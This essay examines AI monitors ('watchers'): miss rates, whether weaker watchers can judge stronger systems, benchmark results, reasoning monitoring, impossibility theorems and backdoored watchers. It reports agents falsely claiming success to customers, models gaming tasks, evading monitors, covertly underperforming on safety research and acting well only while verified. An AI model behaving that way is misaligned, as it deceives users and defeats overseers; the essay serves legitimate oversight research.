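The most useful measurement is the watcher's miss rate on a fresh sample of the first program's real errors. Suppose the first program errs in 1% of cases and its operator can tolerate undetected errors in 0.2% of cases. The watcher may then miss at most 20% of the errors. The operator labels 10,000 decisions from ordinary use, finds about 100 errors and runs the watcher on those. If the watcher misses 10, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 16%, so the pair passes. If there were only ten errors and the watcher missed one, the limit would be 39%, and the operator would need more data. The operator can also use the same 10,000 decisions to measure how often the watcher raises false alarms.

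Hossain and colleagues recommend about 100 trusted labels for measuring shared errors among judges. That is a reasonable start for judges that are often wrong, but if a judge is wrong 8% of the time, 100 labels will reveal only about eight of its errors.

With three or more programs, the operator also has to count how often all of them fail together. Suppose three programs answer four questions. In one case, each pair fails together on a different question, and all three get the fourth one right. In another, all three fail on the first question, and each fails alone on one of the others. In both cases every program fails twice and every pair fails together once, so the pairwise correlations are the same. But only in the second case is there a question that all three get wrong. All 67 models that Chen tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice as many as the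 pairwise correlations predicted.

The operator has to repeat the measurement whenever either program or the task changes, especially after using the watcher's verdicts to train the watched program. If the watcher catches 90 of 100 kinds of error and training removes those 90, the watcher misses all ten that remain.

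## Can a watcher judge a system more capable than itself?

To measure a watcher's miss rate, someone has to label the watched program's errors, and this gets harder as the program improves. A club player who tries to mark a strong chess engine's mistakes will mostly mark moves they don't understand. A weaker program used as a watcher may have the same problem.

People who think a weaker watcher is enough argue that spotting a fault is easier than avoiding it. The F-16's ground-collision system can't fly a mission, but it can detect when the aircraft is about to hit a hillside. Others argue that a strong program already avoids the obvious faults, so only an equally strong judge may be able to see the ones that remain.

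### Weaker watchers in chess

Suppose a chess engine looks ten half-moves ahead, and its watcher, a program of the same design, looks only six. The engine gives up a rook because this wins a queen on the eighth half-move. The watcher finds the loss but not the gain, so it flags a good move. The engine has already considered everything the watcher can find, and the engine's mistakes depend on what happens after the tenth half-move. In this simplified case, the watcher misses every mistake, and all its flags are false alarms.

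The watcher has one advantage, because it only has to check whether the chosen move loses, while the engine has to compare about 35 legal moves. If both examine every continuation, the watcher's task is 35 times smaller. But each further half-move multiplies the work by 35, so with equal computing power the watcher can look only one half-move further ahead than the engine.

A weak watcher does better when it has information that the stronger system lacks. Anyone who can look up a position in an endgame table can catch the strongest chess engine in a mistake without knowing how to play chess. Tests of language models as watchers also suggest that a watcher's access to information often matters more than its capability.

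### Twenty-two language models as watchers

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 22 language models detect misbehavior in other models' work. Each of its 1,505 pairs contains one good and one bad response to the same task. The watcher reads the task and one response and reports whether it finds misbehavior.

The bad responses are of three kinds. In some, a model breaks a safety rule, for example by writing insecure code. In others, it gives in to a hint. The researchers added a line such as "I am certain that the answer is D" to an exam question, and kept the response if a model that had answered correctly without the hint switched to D. In the rest, the model games the task by appearing to succeed without doing what the user wanted.

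Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. The table shows results for four of the watchers, first when they only had to answer yes or no, then when they also had to quote evidence for any misbehavior they reported.

| Watcher | Miss rate, yes or no | False alarm rate, yes or no | Miss rate, with evidence | False alarm rate, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
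| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

When they had to quote evidence, the first three watchers caught more bad responses but also flagged many more good ones. Only Qwen3-14B caught more bad responses while flagging fewer good ones. Across all 22 models, the correlation between the miss rate and the false alarm rate was −0.54, so a watcher that missed few bad responses often just flagged more responses overall.

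If an agent rarely makes bad decisions, a watcher with a false alarm rate of a third or more is of little use, because nearly all its flags will be wrong. These watchers were mostly inexpensive models, and newer ones may well do better. The instructions probably matter too. Claude Code's watcher, which raises far fewer false alarms, works from a list of specific forbidden actions, whereas these watchers were only asked to look for misbehavior in general.

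The watchers were generally best at detecting broken safety rules and often missed responses that had given in to a hint. DeepSeek-V3, for example, missed 1% of the broken rules and 33% of the responses that gave in to a hint. A watcher needs to know what insecure code looks like to recognize it, but it may have to solve a problem to recognize that the hinted answer is wrong. Some of the problems came from a difficult mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions. These results support the view that a judge has to be about as capable as the system it judges.

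Yang and colleagues also tried to train a better watcher from a small model, Qwen3-4B. After training on insecure code, its miss rate for insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of only 3%. But it missed 86% of the programming responses that gamed the task, compared with 49% before. After training on all 153,581 of their examples, it still missed 70% of them, and a model twice the size showed the same pattern. A small watcher can therefore learn to detect a particular fault very well, but only if somebody has already recognized the fault and collected examples of it. A system more capable than its developers may make kinds of mistakes that nobody has yet thought to collect examples of.

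### When the watcher can look up what happened

An airline's AI agent tells a customer that it has issued a $686 refund, but the airline's database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success. Agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 simulated customer-service sessions, and in 616 of those failures they claimed to have succeeded.

Advani had five language models judge a sample of these sessions under several sets of instructions, and reports the results as AUROC scores. The AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.5.

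The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64. Telling the judges exactly what each task required didn't help, and Sonnet then scored 0.63. A much simpler detector scored about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data. It counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to those that appear in few sessions, and learns from labeled sessions which ones tend to accompany a false claim. It takes about a thousandth of a second per session, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

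The judges had relied on how confident the agent sounded. Three of them rated sessions in which the agent confidently but falsely claimed success as more complete than sessions in which it admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. A good judge should rate both as equally incomplete, because the customer gets no refund in either case.

Some of Advani's other comparisons are unfair to the judges. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of sessions, the detector caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. But the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the sessions given to the detector and nearly half of those given to the judge. By flagging 10% of such a set, even a perfect judge could catch only about a fifth of the false successes. The AUROC doesn't depend on this proportion, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is better evidence.

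A second experiment used agents that operate personal apps such as email and shopping. The judges again had to decide whether each agent had completed its task, but this sample contained only failures, half with a claim of success and half with an admission. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5, so the judges' best score of 0.54 reveals little about their ability. Sonnet's scores, between 0.27 and 0.37, are more informative. It rated the falsely claimed successes as more complete than the admitted failures, even though it is a newer and more capable model than any of the agents in this test.

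The word-counting detector also has limits. It learned the habits of particular agents in particular jobs, and its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline sessions and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new job brought one version's AUROC back to about 0.8. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the verdicts, for both detectors and judges. Advani recommends using the detector to choose which sessions people should review, and comparing the agent's claims directly with the database when the stakes are high.

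Such a comparison needs very little intelligence. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools whose correct results a program can recompute. In one experiment, Gurram secretly changed one detail of an agent's first request, such as replacing London with Manchester. A checker with fixed rules measured a rise in the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%, or 22 percentage points. A panel of three language models judging the same answers estimated a rise of only 2.5 points.

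The panel could not have done much better, because it compared the answers with stored descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which don't give the temperature. Three people with the same descriptions agreed closely with one another but also made mistakes. On a sample of 85 runs, their majority verdict differed from the checker's 18 times. The recomputed results supported the checker in 16 of these cases and the people in none, with two unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without using any tool.

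A checker of this kind is reliable only if the facts it uses are correct. The benchmark's lists of correct steps contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks, so Gurram had to derive the correct steps from the requests. Gurram also tried a fast monitor that used fixed rules to withhold suspicious answers during a run. It did no better than withholding the same share of answers at random.

The customer can sometimes check the agent's work. In two of Advani's three customer-service settings, airline and retail, only the agent could change the records, and 45% and 48% of its failures were false successes. In the third, telecom support, the simulated customer could check the state of the service independently, and 3% of the agent's failures were false successes. This was the only setting with such a check, and it had only 15 false successes, so something else about telecom tasks may explain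 the difference.

### When the watcher must judge quality

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. No database records whether a research plan is good, so ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

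The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and narrowly.

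Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length. Baig and colleagues found that showing the same two proposals in the opposite order changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

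The capability gap can't explain these results, because many of the judges were newer and more capable than Opus 4.6, which wrote the proposals, and they still disagreed with the researchers about which ones were good. It is also unclear how often the researchers were right. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. A commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and apparently had no web search. Both the researchers and Fable 5 might do better with more time and information.

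According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, newer models score lower once testers remove a shortcut, especially OpenAI's models, and scores eventually fall below chance. A model that knew nothing and guessed would score about 50%, so a model that really is below chance, and not just unlucky on 92 pairs, must consistently prefer something that the researchers dislike. Mowshowitz suggests that the models may have a different philosophy of research.

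The test can't determine whose philosophy is better. A model with better judgment than the researchers would also disagree with them and lose marks for it. This is a serious problem for testing whether a watcher can judge a more capable system, because the people grading the watcher may be less capable than the system.

### When the consequences lie ahead

Some faults can't be confirmed when the decision is made because the relevant facts don't exist yet. For example, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes a test in which models predicted which papers would gain citations faster, based on a short statement of each paper's core idea. The rough minimum for superhuman judgment was the score Gemini 2.5 Pro reached when it could read each paper's whole introduction and methods section. The paper concludes that the leading models did not have superhuman judgment. The test used 2025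 models, and a paper can attract citations for reasons other than quality.

Models do much better when they can try things and learn from the results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model works on one of eight AI research problems by designing experiments. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments and reports the results, and the model then decides what to try next. Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, meaning its experiments needed less than half as much computation to reach the same score. The size of this advantage is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

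TasteVal measures how well a model designs experiments, not how well it judges somebody else's plan, so the comparison with TASTE is loose. But it suggests a way to help a weak watcher. The watcher could have someone run a small version of a plan and look at the outcome, instead of predicting whether the plan will work. If an agent proposes a change to an online shop's software, for example, the watcher can require a trial on 1% of customers and compare sales and error reports with those of the other 99%, without having to understand the change. This works only if the harm shows up during the trial, on a small scale, and isn't too serious to risk. A one-week trial in March would miss a change that corrupts every record at the end of the financial year.

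### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning might also help a weaker watcher, because following an argument is usually easier than inventing it. For example, a chess player who would never have thought of giving up a rook can understand the move once the engine shows how it wins the queen. However, this only helps if the written reasons are correct and are the ones that led to the decision.

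In Advani's study, a watcher that followed one model's reasoning would have found a plausible argument for a false conclusion. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it acts, falsely reported success in 79% of its failures, the highest rate in the study, compared with 13% for GPT-5.2. Its reasoning included no check that the requested action had taken effect, only an argument that it should have worked, and the model then told the customer that it had.

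An agent's own account may also make judges less accurate. When Advani removed the agent's closing message, four of the five judges became slightly more accurate, and Sonnet's AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.64. With about 200 sessions, differences this small could be due to chance, but they are consistent with Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's commentary from the watcher in auto mode.

Written reasoning is more useful for revealing a motive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks how often the model reasons about how it will be graded, which would be hard to learn from its actions alone. It also warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability. Incriminating reasoning is strong evidence of a problem, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that there is no problem.

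This kind of monitoring may also be getting weaker. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the newer model better than GPT-6 Astra at evading it in some tests, though he adds that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they could see both the model's reasoning and its actions. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, he describes a case suggesting that a model can deliberately do poor work without making this obvious in its reasoning. Training may contribute to the problem. A researcher at the Center for AI Safety explains in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that a model can learn that evading its monitors is an efficient way to earn rewards.

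### An experiment that would decide

These studies don't settle the dispute, because none of them varied the capability gap while keeping everything else the same. Chess endgames would make this possible, since endgame tables show exactly which moves are mistakes.

A researcher could create four versions of one engine, differing in strength, by letting it examine 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 positions per move. Each version plays moves from a large random sample of endgame positions, and the tables show which moves were mistakes. Each version then watches each of the others, without access to the tables. The researcher sets every watcher's threshold so that it flags 5% of the good moves, and records what share of each player's mistakes the watcher misses.

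If spotting a fault is much easier than avoiding it, the 1,000-position watcher should catch most of the mistakes made by the 100,000-position player. If a watcher must be as capable as the player to judge it, then as the gap between them widens, the watcher's miss rate should rise towards 95%, the rate expected from flagging 5% of all moves at random.

The experiment needs a large sample because strong engines rarely make mistakes in simple endings. After a short search, Leela made about one mistake in 29,000 four-piece positions, so collecting 300 mistakes at that rate would take nearly nine million positions. Mistakes would be more common in positions with more pieces.

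The researcher could then keep the gap in strength fixed and change the watcher's information or design. One variant would show the watcher the line of play that the player expected, which is the closest thing in chess to written reasoning. Another would replace the watcher with an equally strong engine of a different design, to separate the effect of weakness from the effect of shared errors. If these changes reduced the miss rate more than a tenfold increase in search did, developers would do better to spend money on the watcher's information and design than on its size.

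Results from chess might not carry over to research proposals, where nobody has a table of correct answers. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has more cases than TASTE, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a conference. But its labels come from reviewers' soundness scores, so they are still human judgments. A better test would be to carry out the proposals and record which ones produced useful results. The 92 pairs in TASTE involve only 50 different proposals. If each could be tried within TasteVal's limit of 40 hours on a high-end AI chip, the whole set would take at most 2,000 chip-hours. People would still have to decide which results were useful, but they could base their decisions on the results themselves.

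## Can any watcher give a guarantee, and who checks the watcher?

Nearly every watcher that researchers have tested misses something. People who depend on a watcher may want a guarantee that it will never let a bad decision through. Several computer scientists have proved theorems that seem to rule out such a guarantee, but whether they do depends on how each theorem defines the watcher's task.

### Rice's theorem

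A semantic property of a program concerns what the program does, such as whether it ever deletes a user's files. Whether its text contains the word "delete" is not a semantic property, and any search tool can check it. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide a semantic property for every program, unless all programs have the property or none do. Deciding a property means always giving the right yes-or-no answer in a finite time.

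The theorem builds on Alan Turing's earlier proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. The program would run forever if the algorithm predicted it would stop, and stop if the algorithm predicted it would run forever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

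Suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program ever deletes files. To find out whether some program *Q* stops, someone could write a new program that simulates *Q* without letting it delete real files, then deletes a file when the simulation ends. The new program deletes a file only if *Q* stops, so the algorithm would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. Running *Q* doesn't solve it either, because although people will eventually find out if *Q* stops, a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day.

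*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) applies this to a robot guard. An engineer with a criminal past has delivered the software for a railway switch, and the robot must keep her in custody if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working. The robot has the complete source code, and there is a right answer, but no algorithm can find it in every case. This remains true even if the engineer guarantees that the software always responds quickly. Her software could respond to an input of length *n* by simulating *n* steps of another program, and misdirect the train if that program stops within those steps. Each response is quick, but to know whether any input is dangerous, the robot would have to know whether the other program ever stops.

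Chess has finitely many positions, and an algorithm could in principle evaluate them all, so Rice's theorem doesn't explain why chess moves are hard to check. Strictly speaking, an algorithm could also check every state of any real computer, because its memory is finite. But a computer with *M* bits of memory has 2^*M* possible states, and Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that engineers would need a much bigger computer to check it, and an even bigger one to check the second computer.

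### A robot that defeats its observer

Rice's theorem concerns what can be decided from a program alone. In *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) asked whether an observer who knows a robot's program and can also watch the robot act can tell if it always obeys a given rule. The rule can be legal, ethical or anything else that people can state formally. In their model, the robot repeats a cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and each cycle ends in a finite time.

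They first consider robots with unlimited memory. One robot obeys the rule, but in every round it also runs another 100 steps of an unrelated computation. If that computation ever ends, the robot starts breaking the rule. An algorithm that could always tell whether such robots obey the rule would again solve Turing's problem.

Their main result doesn't require unlimited memory, and it concerns a single action, a message that one robot is about to send to another. The observer has access to both robots' programs and current internal states, and uses a module to find out whether the message will obey the rule. The module must always answer yes or no, and a robot must be able to run it too. It could be an algorithm or an oracle, a device that gives answers by unknown means.

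Suppose the receiving robot is at a junction, and the rule allows the sender to tell it "go left" but not "go right". The sender's program does the following:

1. Read the receiver's program.
2. Use the module to find out whether a robot with that program would send this receiver a permitted message.
3. If the answer is yes, send "go right". If the answer is no, send "go left".

When both robots have this program, the sender is asking about itself. If the module answers yes, the sender sends the forbidden message. If it answers no, the sender sends the permitted one. The module is wrong in both cases. (A module that worked by simulating the sender would never answer at all, because the simulated sender would call the module, which would start another simulation.)

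The proof assumes that programmers can combine parts of robot programs freely. It also assumes that in certain exceptional situations, such as the one at the junction, the message depends only on the sender's program and on the receiver's program, state and surroundings, so the observer and the sender give the module the same input. The rule must be non-trivial, meaning that in at least one of these situations a robot could send either a message that obeys the rule or one that breaks it. The module must also be deterministic, though randomness might not help much, because the sender could run a random module many times and go against its usual answer.

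Under these assumptions, no module can judge every robot correctly. If the module is an algorithm, a program that defeats it exists whether or not anyone has written it. Keeping the module secret would only make it harder for an attacker to build the contrary robot.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, consider a verifier that reads a robot's program, tests the robot in situations of its choice and then gives a final verdict. A robot that can detect the verdict can obey the rule until then, perhaps by doing nothing, and afterwards break it if it passed or keep obeying if it failed, so either verdict is wrong. The proof assumes that the verifier would reach the same verdict whichever test it chose, which Wiedermann and van Leeuwen concede is a strong requirement. Still, Volkswagen used a similar trick when it programmed its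 engines to reduce emissions only during monitoring, a case Yampolskiy (2024) cites in *On monitorability of AI*.

### What people can prove about a system they trust

The module at the junction might have done better if it could have answered "I don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, allow this and arrive at a different limit. They define three properties of an AI system:

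- It is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know" as often as it likes.
- People *trust* it if they assume that it is accurate, whether or not they have good reasons.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to some instance of a task, the system has at least some chance of solving that instance too.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three.

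Suppose a system *A* tells programmers whether their programs always stop. Someone writes a program that runs *A* on that same program. If *A* answers "always stops", the program enters an endless loop. If *A* gives any other answer, the program stops at once. An accurate *A* can't answer "always stops", because this answer would make itself false. *A* must therefore give some other answer, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts *A* can follow this argument and prove that the program stops, but *A* can never say so. (This version assumes that *A* always finishes and never answers at random. Panigrahy and Sharan remove both assumptions with a program that examines written records of *A*'s runs.)

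The people can give the right answer without making it false because the program contradicts *A*, not them. They don't need to be cleverer than *A* to do this, and a second AI that assumed *A* was accurate could give the same answer. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore distance themselves from John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued from similar mathematics that human minds can do what no machine can.

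The theorem is also no reason to trust *A*. If *A* is inaccurate, it may approve the program, which then runs forever, and the people who trusted *A* will have reached a false conclusion. Human-level reasoning is a very strict standard here, because a system that fails on this one contrived program doesn't meet it. An accurate, trusted system could still be better than every human at chess, medicine and ordinary programming.

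A time limit doesn't remove the problem. Suppose *A* must determine whether a program will still be running after a million steps. A contrary program runs *A* on itself, stops if *A* answers "still running", and otherwise loops forever. If *A* answered "still running" after a thousand steps, the program would stop almost immediately, making the answer false. To be accurate, *A* must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly a million steps, although people who trust *A* can prove in a few lines that the program will still be running. Similarly, if *A* always finishes and never enters any of a list of harmful states, it can't recognize every program that avoids those states. Training *A* to recognize its contrary program only produces a new system with its own contrary program.

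Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that are only roughly right. A system that answers partly at random counts as calibrated if, whenever it sometimes answers "stops" for a program, the share of runs in which it does so is within 25 percentage points of the program's real chance of stopping. The same goes for "doesn't stop". The contrary program now runs *A* on its own code many times to estimate how often *A* answers "stops". It loops forever if the estimate is above half and stops if it is below. If *A* answers "stops" 80% of the time, the program stops at most 1% of the time, and if *A* answers "stops" 30% of the time, the program stops at least 99% of the time. *A* can avoid being badly wrong only by always abstaining, even though people who trust *A* can prove that the program has at least a 99% chance of stopping.

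Panigrahy and Sharan use a stricter meaning of calibration than usual, requiring the system to be nearly right about every program. Weather forecasters are calibrated in the usual sense if it rains on about 80% of the days for which they give an 80% chance, even if they are far off on some of those days. A measured record like Waymo's gives only an average, so Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem doesn't apply to it.

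### What the theorems leave open

One reply is that these theorems concern all of a program's possible behaviour, whereas a watcher only has to judge the decision in front of it. This answers Rice's theorem well but doesn't fully answer van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, whose main result is about a single message. However, their module has to predict that message from the programs of the two robots and the receiver's state and surroundings. A guard that holds back the message for inspection after the sender has chosen it doesn't have to predict anything. At the junction, it only has to read whether the message is "go left" or "go right", and by then the sender can no longer do the opposite.

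Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann say that ethical rules should leave no room for differing opinions, and give the rules of chess as an example. But a module that has to predict whether a program will follow the rules can be wrong even when the rules are clear. A chess program could use the module to predict whether its own next move will be legal, and make an illegal move if the prediction is yes. An arbiter who looks at the board would still catch every illegal move.

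Wiedermann and van Leeuwen therefore go too far when they say their results rule out "ethical governors", programs that keep a robot from acting unethically as it operates. Their results rule out a governor that always predicts correctly, but not one that inspects every action before the robot carries it out, at least where the action itself shows whether it is permitted. Waiting until after the governor's verdict to misbehave also doesn't help the robot if the governor never stops watching. If an action is wrong only because of its later consequences, the governor has to predict them, and it can be mistaken.

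Melo and colleagues turn this reply into a design. A judging program checks each output of an AI model and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one that it approves. As long as the model always produces an output in a finite time, which a limit on the number of steps can ensure, every output of the combined system is guaranteed to be one the judging program approves. Simplex works on the same principle. Melo and colleagues warn that the guarantee can fail for an agent that runs the model in a loop, because the judging program examines only one output at a time. For example, a program that approves any payment below $1,000 will also approve ten payments of $900 to the same account, unless it tracks the total.

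A watcher can also approve a program only after finding a proof that the program is safe, and refuse all others. Such a watcher never approves an unsafe program, and Rice's theorem doesn't forbid it, because the theorem is about algorithms that must always answer yes or no correctly. Even the module at the junction can avoid a miss by answering no. The sender then sends the permitted message, so the module's mistake is a false alarm.

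This caution makes the watcher refuse some good programs. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem shows that these can include programs that people can easily prove are good. A miss rate of zero doesn't by itself make a watcher useful, because a watcher that refuses every program also has one. How much the refusals matter depends on how many useful programs the watcher refuses, and the theorems don't give that number.

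The third reply is to accept only programs built to be checkable. Rice's theorem is about all possible programs, but a buyer doesn't have to consider them all. Englert and colleagues recommend that makers of autonomous machines supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Melo and colleagues suggest starting with components proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. Even van Leeuwen and Wiedermann end by suggesting limits on which programs to allow.

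It is unclear how much of today's AI could meet this standard. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes running, so an algorithm could in principle test it on every input of a given size. In practice, there are usually far too many inputs to test. Melo and colleagues mention a method that examines whole regions of inputs at once, but someone still has to write down what counts as a good output.

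Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a certificate for one fixed program doesn't cover what the program will become if it can rewrite itself. No algorithm can always tell whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite, so only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can keep its certificate automatically. But an operator doesn't need to predict this for every rewrite, because she can keep running the old version until the new one has its own proof. Gumbau Mezquita would call this a sacrifice, since every way of containing a general AI gives up some of its freedom to change, the speed of verification or the exactness of the guarantee. It is a sacrifice, but it seems a small one for a program that controls an aircraft.

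Englert and colleagues worry that governments will misuse theorems showing that every algorithm must fail in some case, by excusing a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon as "*provably* unavoidable". Such a theorem wouldn't support that excuse, because it doesn't show that the weapon had to fail in that particular case.

### Who watches the watcher?

A watcher is also a program, so somebody may have written it badly or tampered with it. A second watcher could check the first, but then somebody has to check the second. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this regress never ends, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, and is therefore just as hard to certify.

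The argument is plausible if the supervisor has to work out without help what an arbitrary program will do, but it fails if the supervisor only has to check evidence or enforce a simple limit. The checker for sorting programs needs just 14 lines, however complicated the sorting program is. If each watcher is much simpler than the program it watches, the regress soon reaches one that people can read and understand. The size of the remaining trusted base then matters most.

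The clearest example of a small trusted base is the kernel of a proof checker such as Lean. Someone who accepts a Lean-checked theorem has to trust only the kernel, the theorem's statement, the axioms, and the compiler and computer used to run the kernel.

The kernel checks whether each step of a given proof follows the rules, and it will reject a true statement if the proof is faulty. It never decides whether an arbitrary statement is true, so it doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that one particular kernel is correct, but that proof would need a checker too. Programmers can reduce the risk of error by writing several kernels separately and running each proof through all of them. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that the kernels might still share some mistakes, probably in the hardest parts.

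The logic behind a kernel can't be removed from the base in this way. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If the kernel's logic contained a contradiction, the kernel could accept a proof of anything. Logicians can prove that logic consistent only by using assumptions that go beyond it. Even the most rigorous of the four proposals therefore depends a little on a track record, namely that mathematicians have used similar systems for decades without finding a contradiction.

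A simple guard has a larger trusted base than a kernel, because it depends on the physical world. A braking guard's trusted base includes the formula, the code, the distance sensor, the brakes and the assumption about how slippery the road is. Engineers can inspect the formula and the code as closely as a kernel, but they can only test the sensor and the brakes.

Yampolskiy suggests, as one of several partial remedies, that AI systems could monitor each other's code and behaviour. He also quotes a proposal by Alexey Turchin to give several copies of an AI slightly different versions of the same task and shut them all down if they reach radically different conclusions. Such arrangements remove the need to trust any single watcher, but people still have to trust that the watchers won't all fail on the same decision.

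Suppose each watcher misses 10% of bad decisions, and 2% of bad decisions would fool every watcher of this kind. If the watchers' other misses are independent, two watchers together miss about 2.7% and three miss about 2.05%. Adding more watchers of this kind never brings the miss rate below 2%.

The watchers may also have been sabotaged. Yampolskiy describes a result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor in it. Anyone with the secret key can then reverse the model's verdict on any input by changing the input slightly, so an attacker could get a watcher to approve a command it would otherwise block. Without the key, no efficient test can find the backdoor, and in one version this holds even for a tester with full access to the model. A buyer therefore can't check a learned watcher by reading its numbers, as they could check a kernel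 by reading its code, and has to trust whoever trained it.

Yampolskiy adds that if watchers must keep up with increasingly capable systems, they may also become hard to understand and control. A watcher that can only allow or block actions is less dangerous than one that can also run commands, but it can still do harm by blocking an action when it is needed.

In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, Etzioni and Etzioni ask who will guard their AI Guardians, and answer that people should have the ultimate say. Every operational system and every guardian should have an on/off switch, and none should be completely autonomous. The people who build and use these systems are responsible for what the systems do, so they should also have authority over them.

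The switch settles who is in charge, which the other answers don't. With a proof checker or two watchers, someone still has to decide which theorems are worth proving or what to watch for. But the switch adds people to the trusted base, along with their attention, judgment and speed. When an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet, a person was reviewing the alert within about 18 minutes. That is a good response time for a slow problem, but far too late when a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

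Turning a system off must also be safe, and it may not be for an airplane's controller in flight. Turning off a guardian, as pilots can do with Auto GCAS, removes its protection.

The person at the switch usually relies on a watcher to know when to use it, so if the watcher misses a problem, nobody presses the switch. Engineers can at least design the system to go into a safe state unless the watcher reports every few seconds that all is well. This protects people if the watcher crashes, but not if it keeps running and wrongly reports that all is well.
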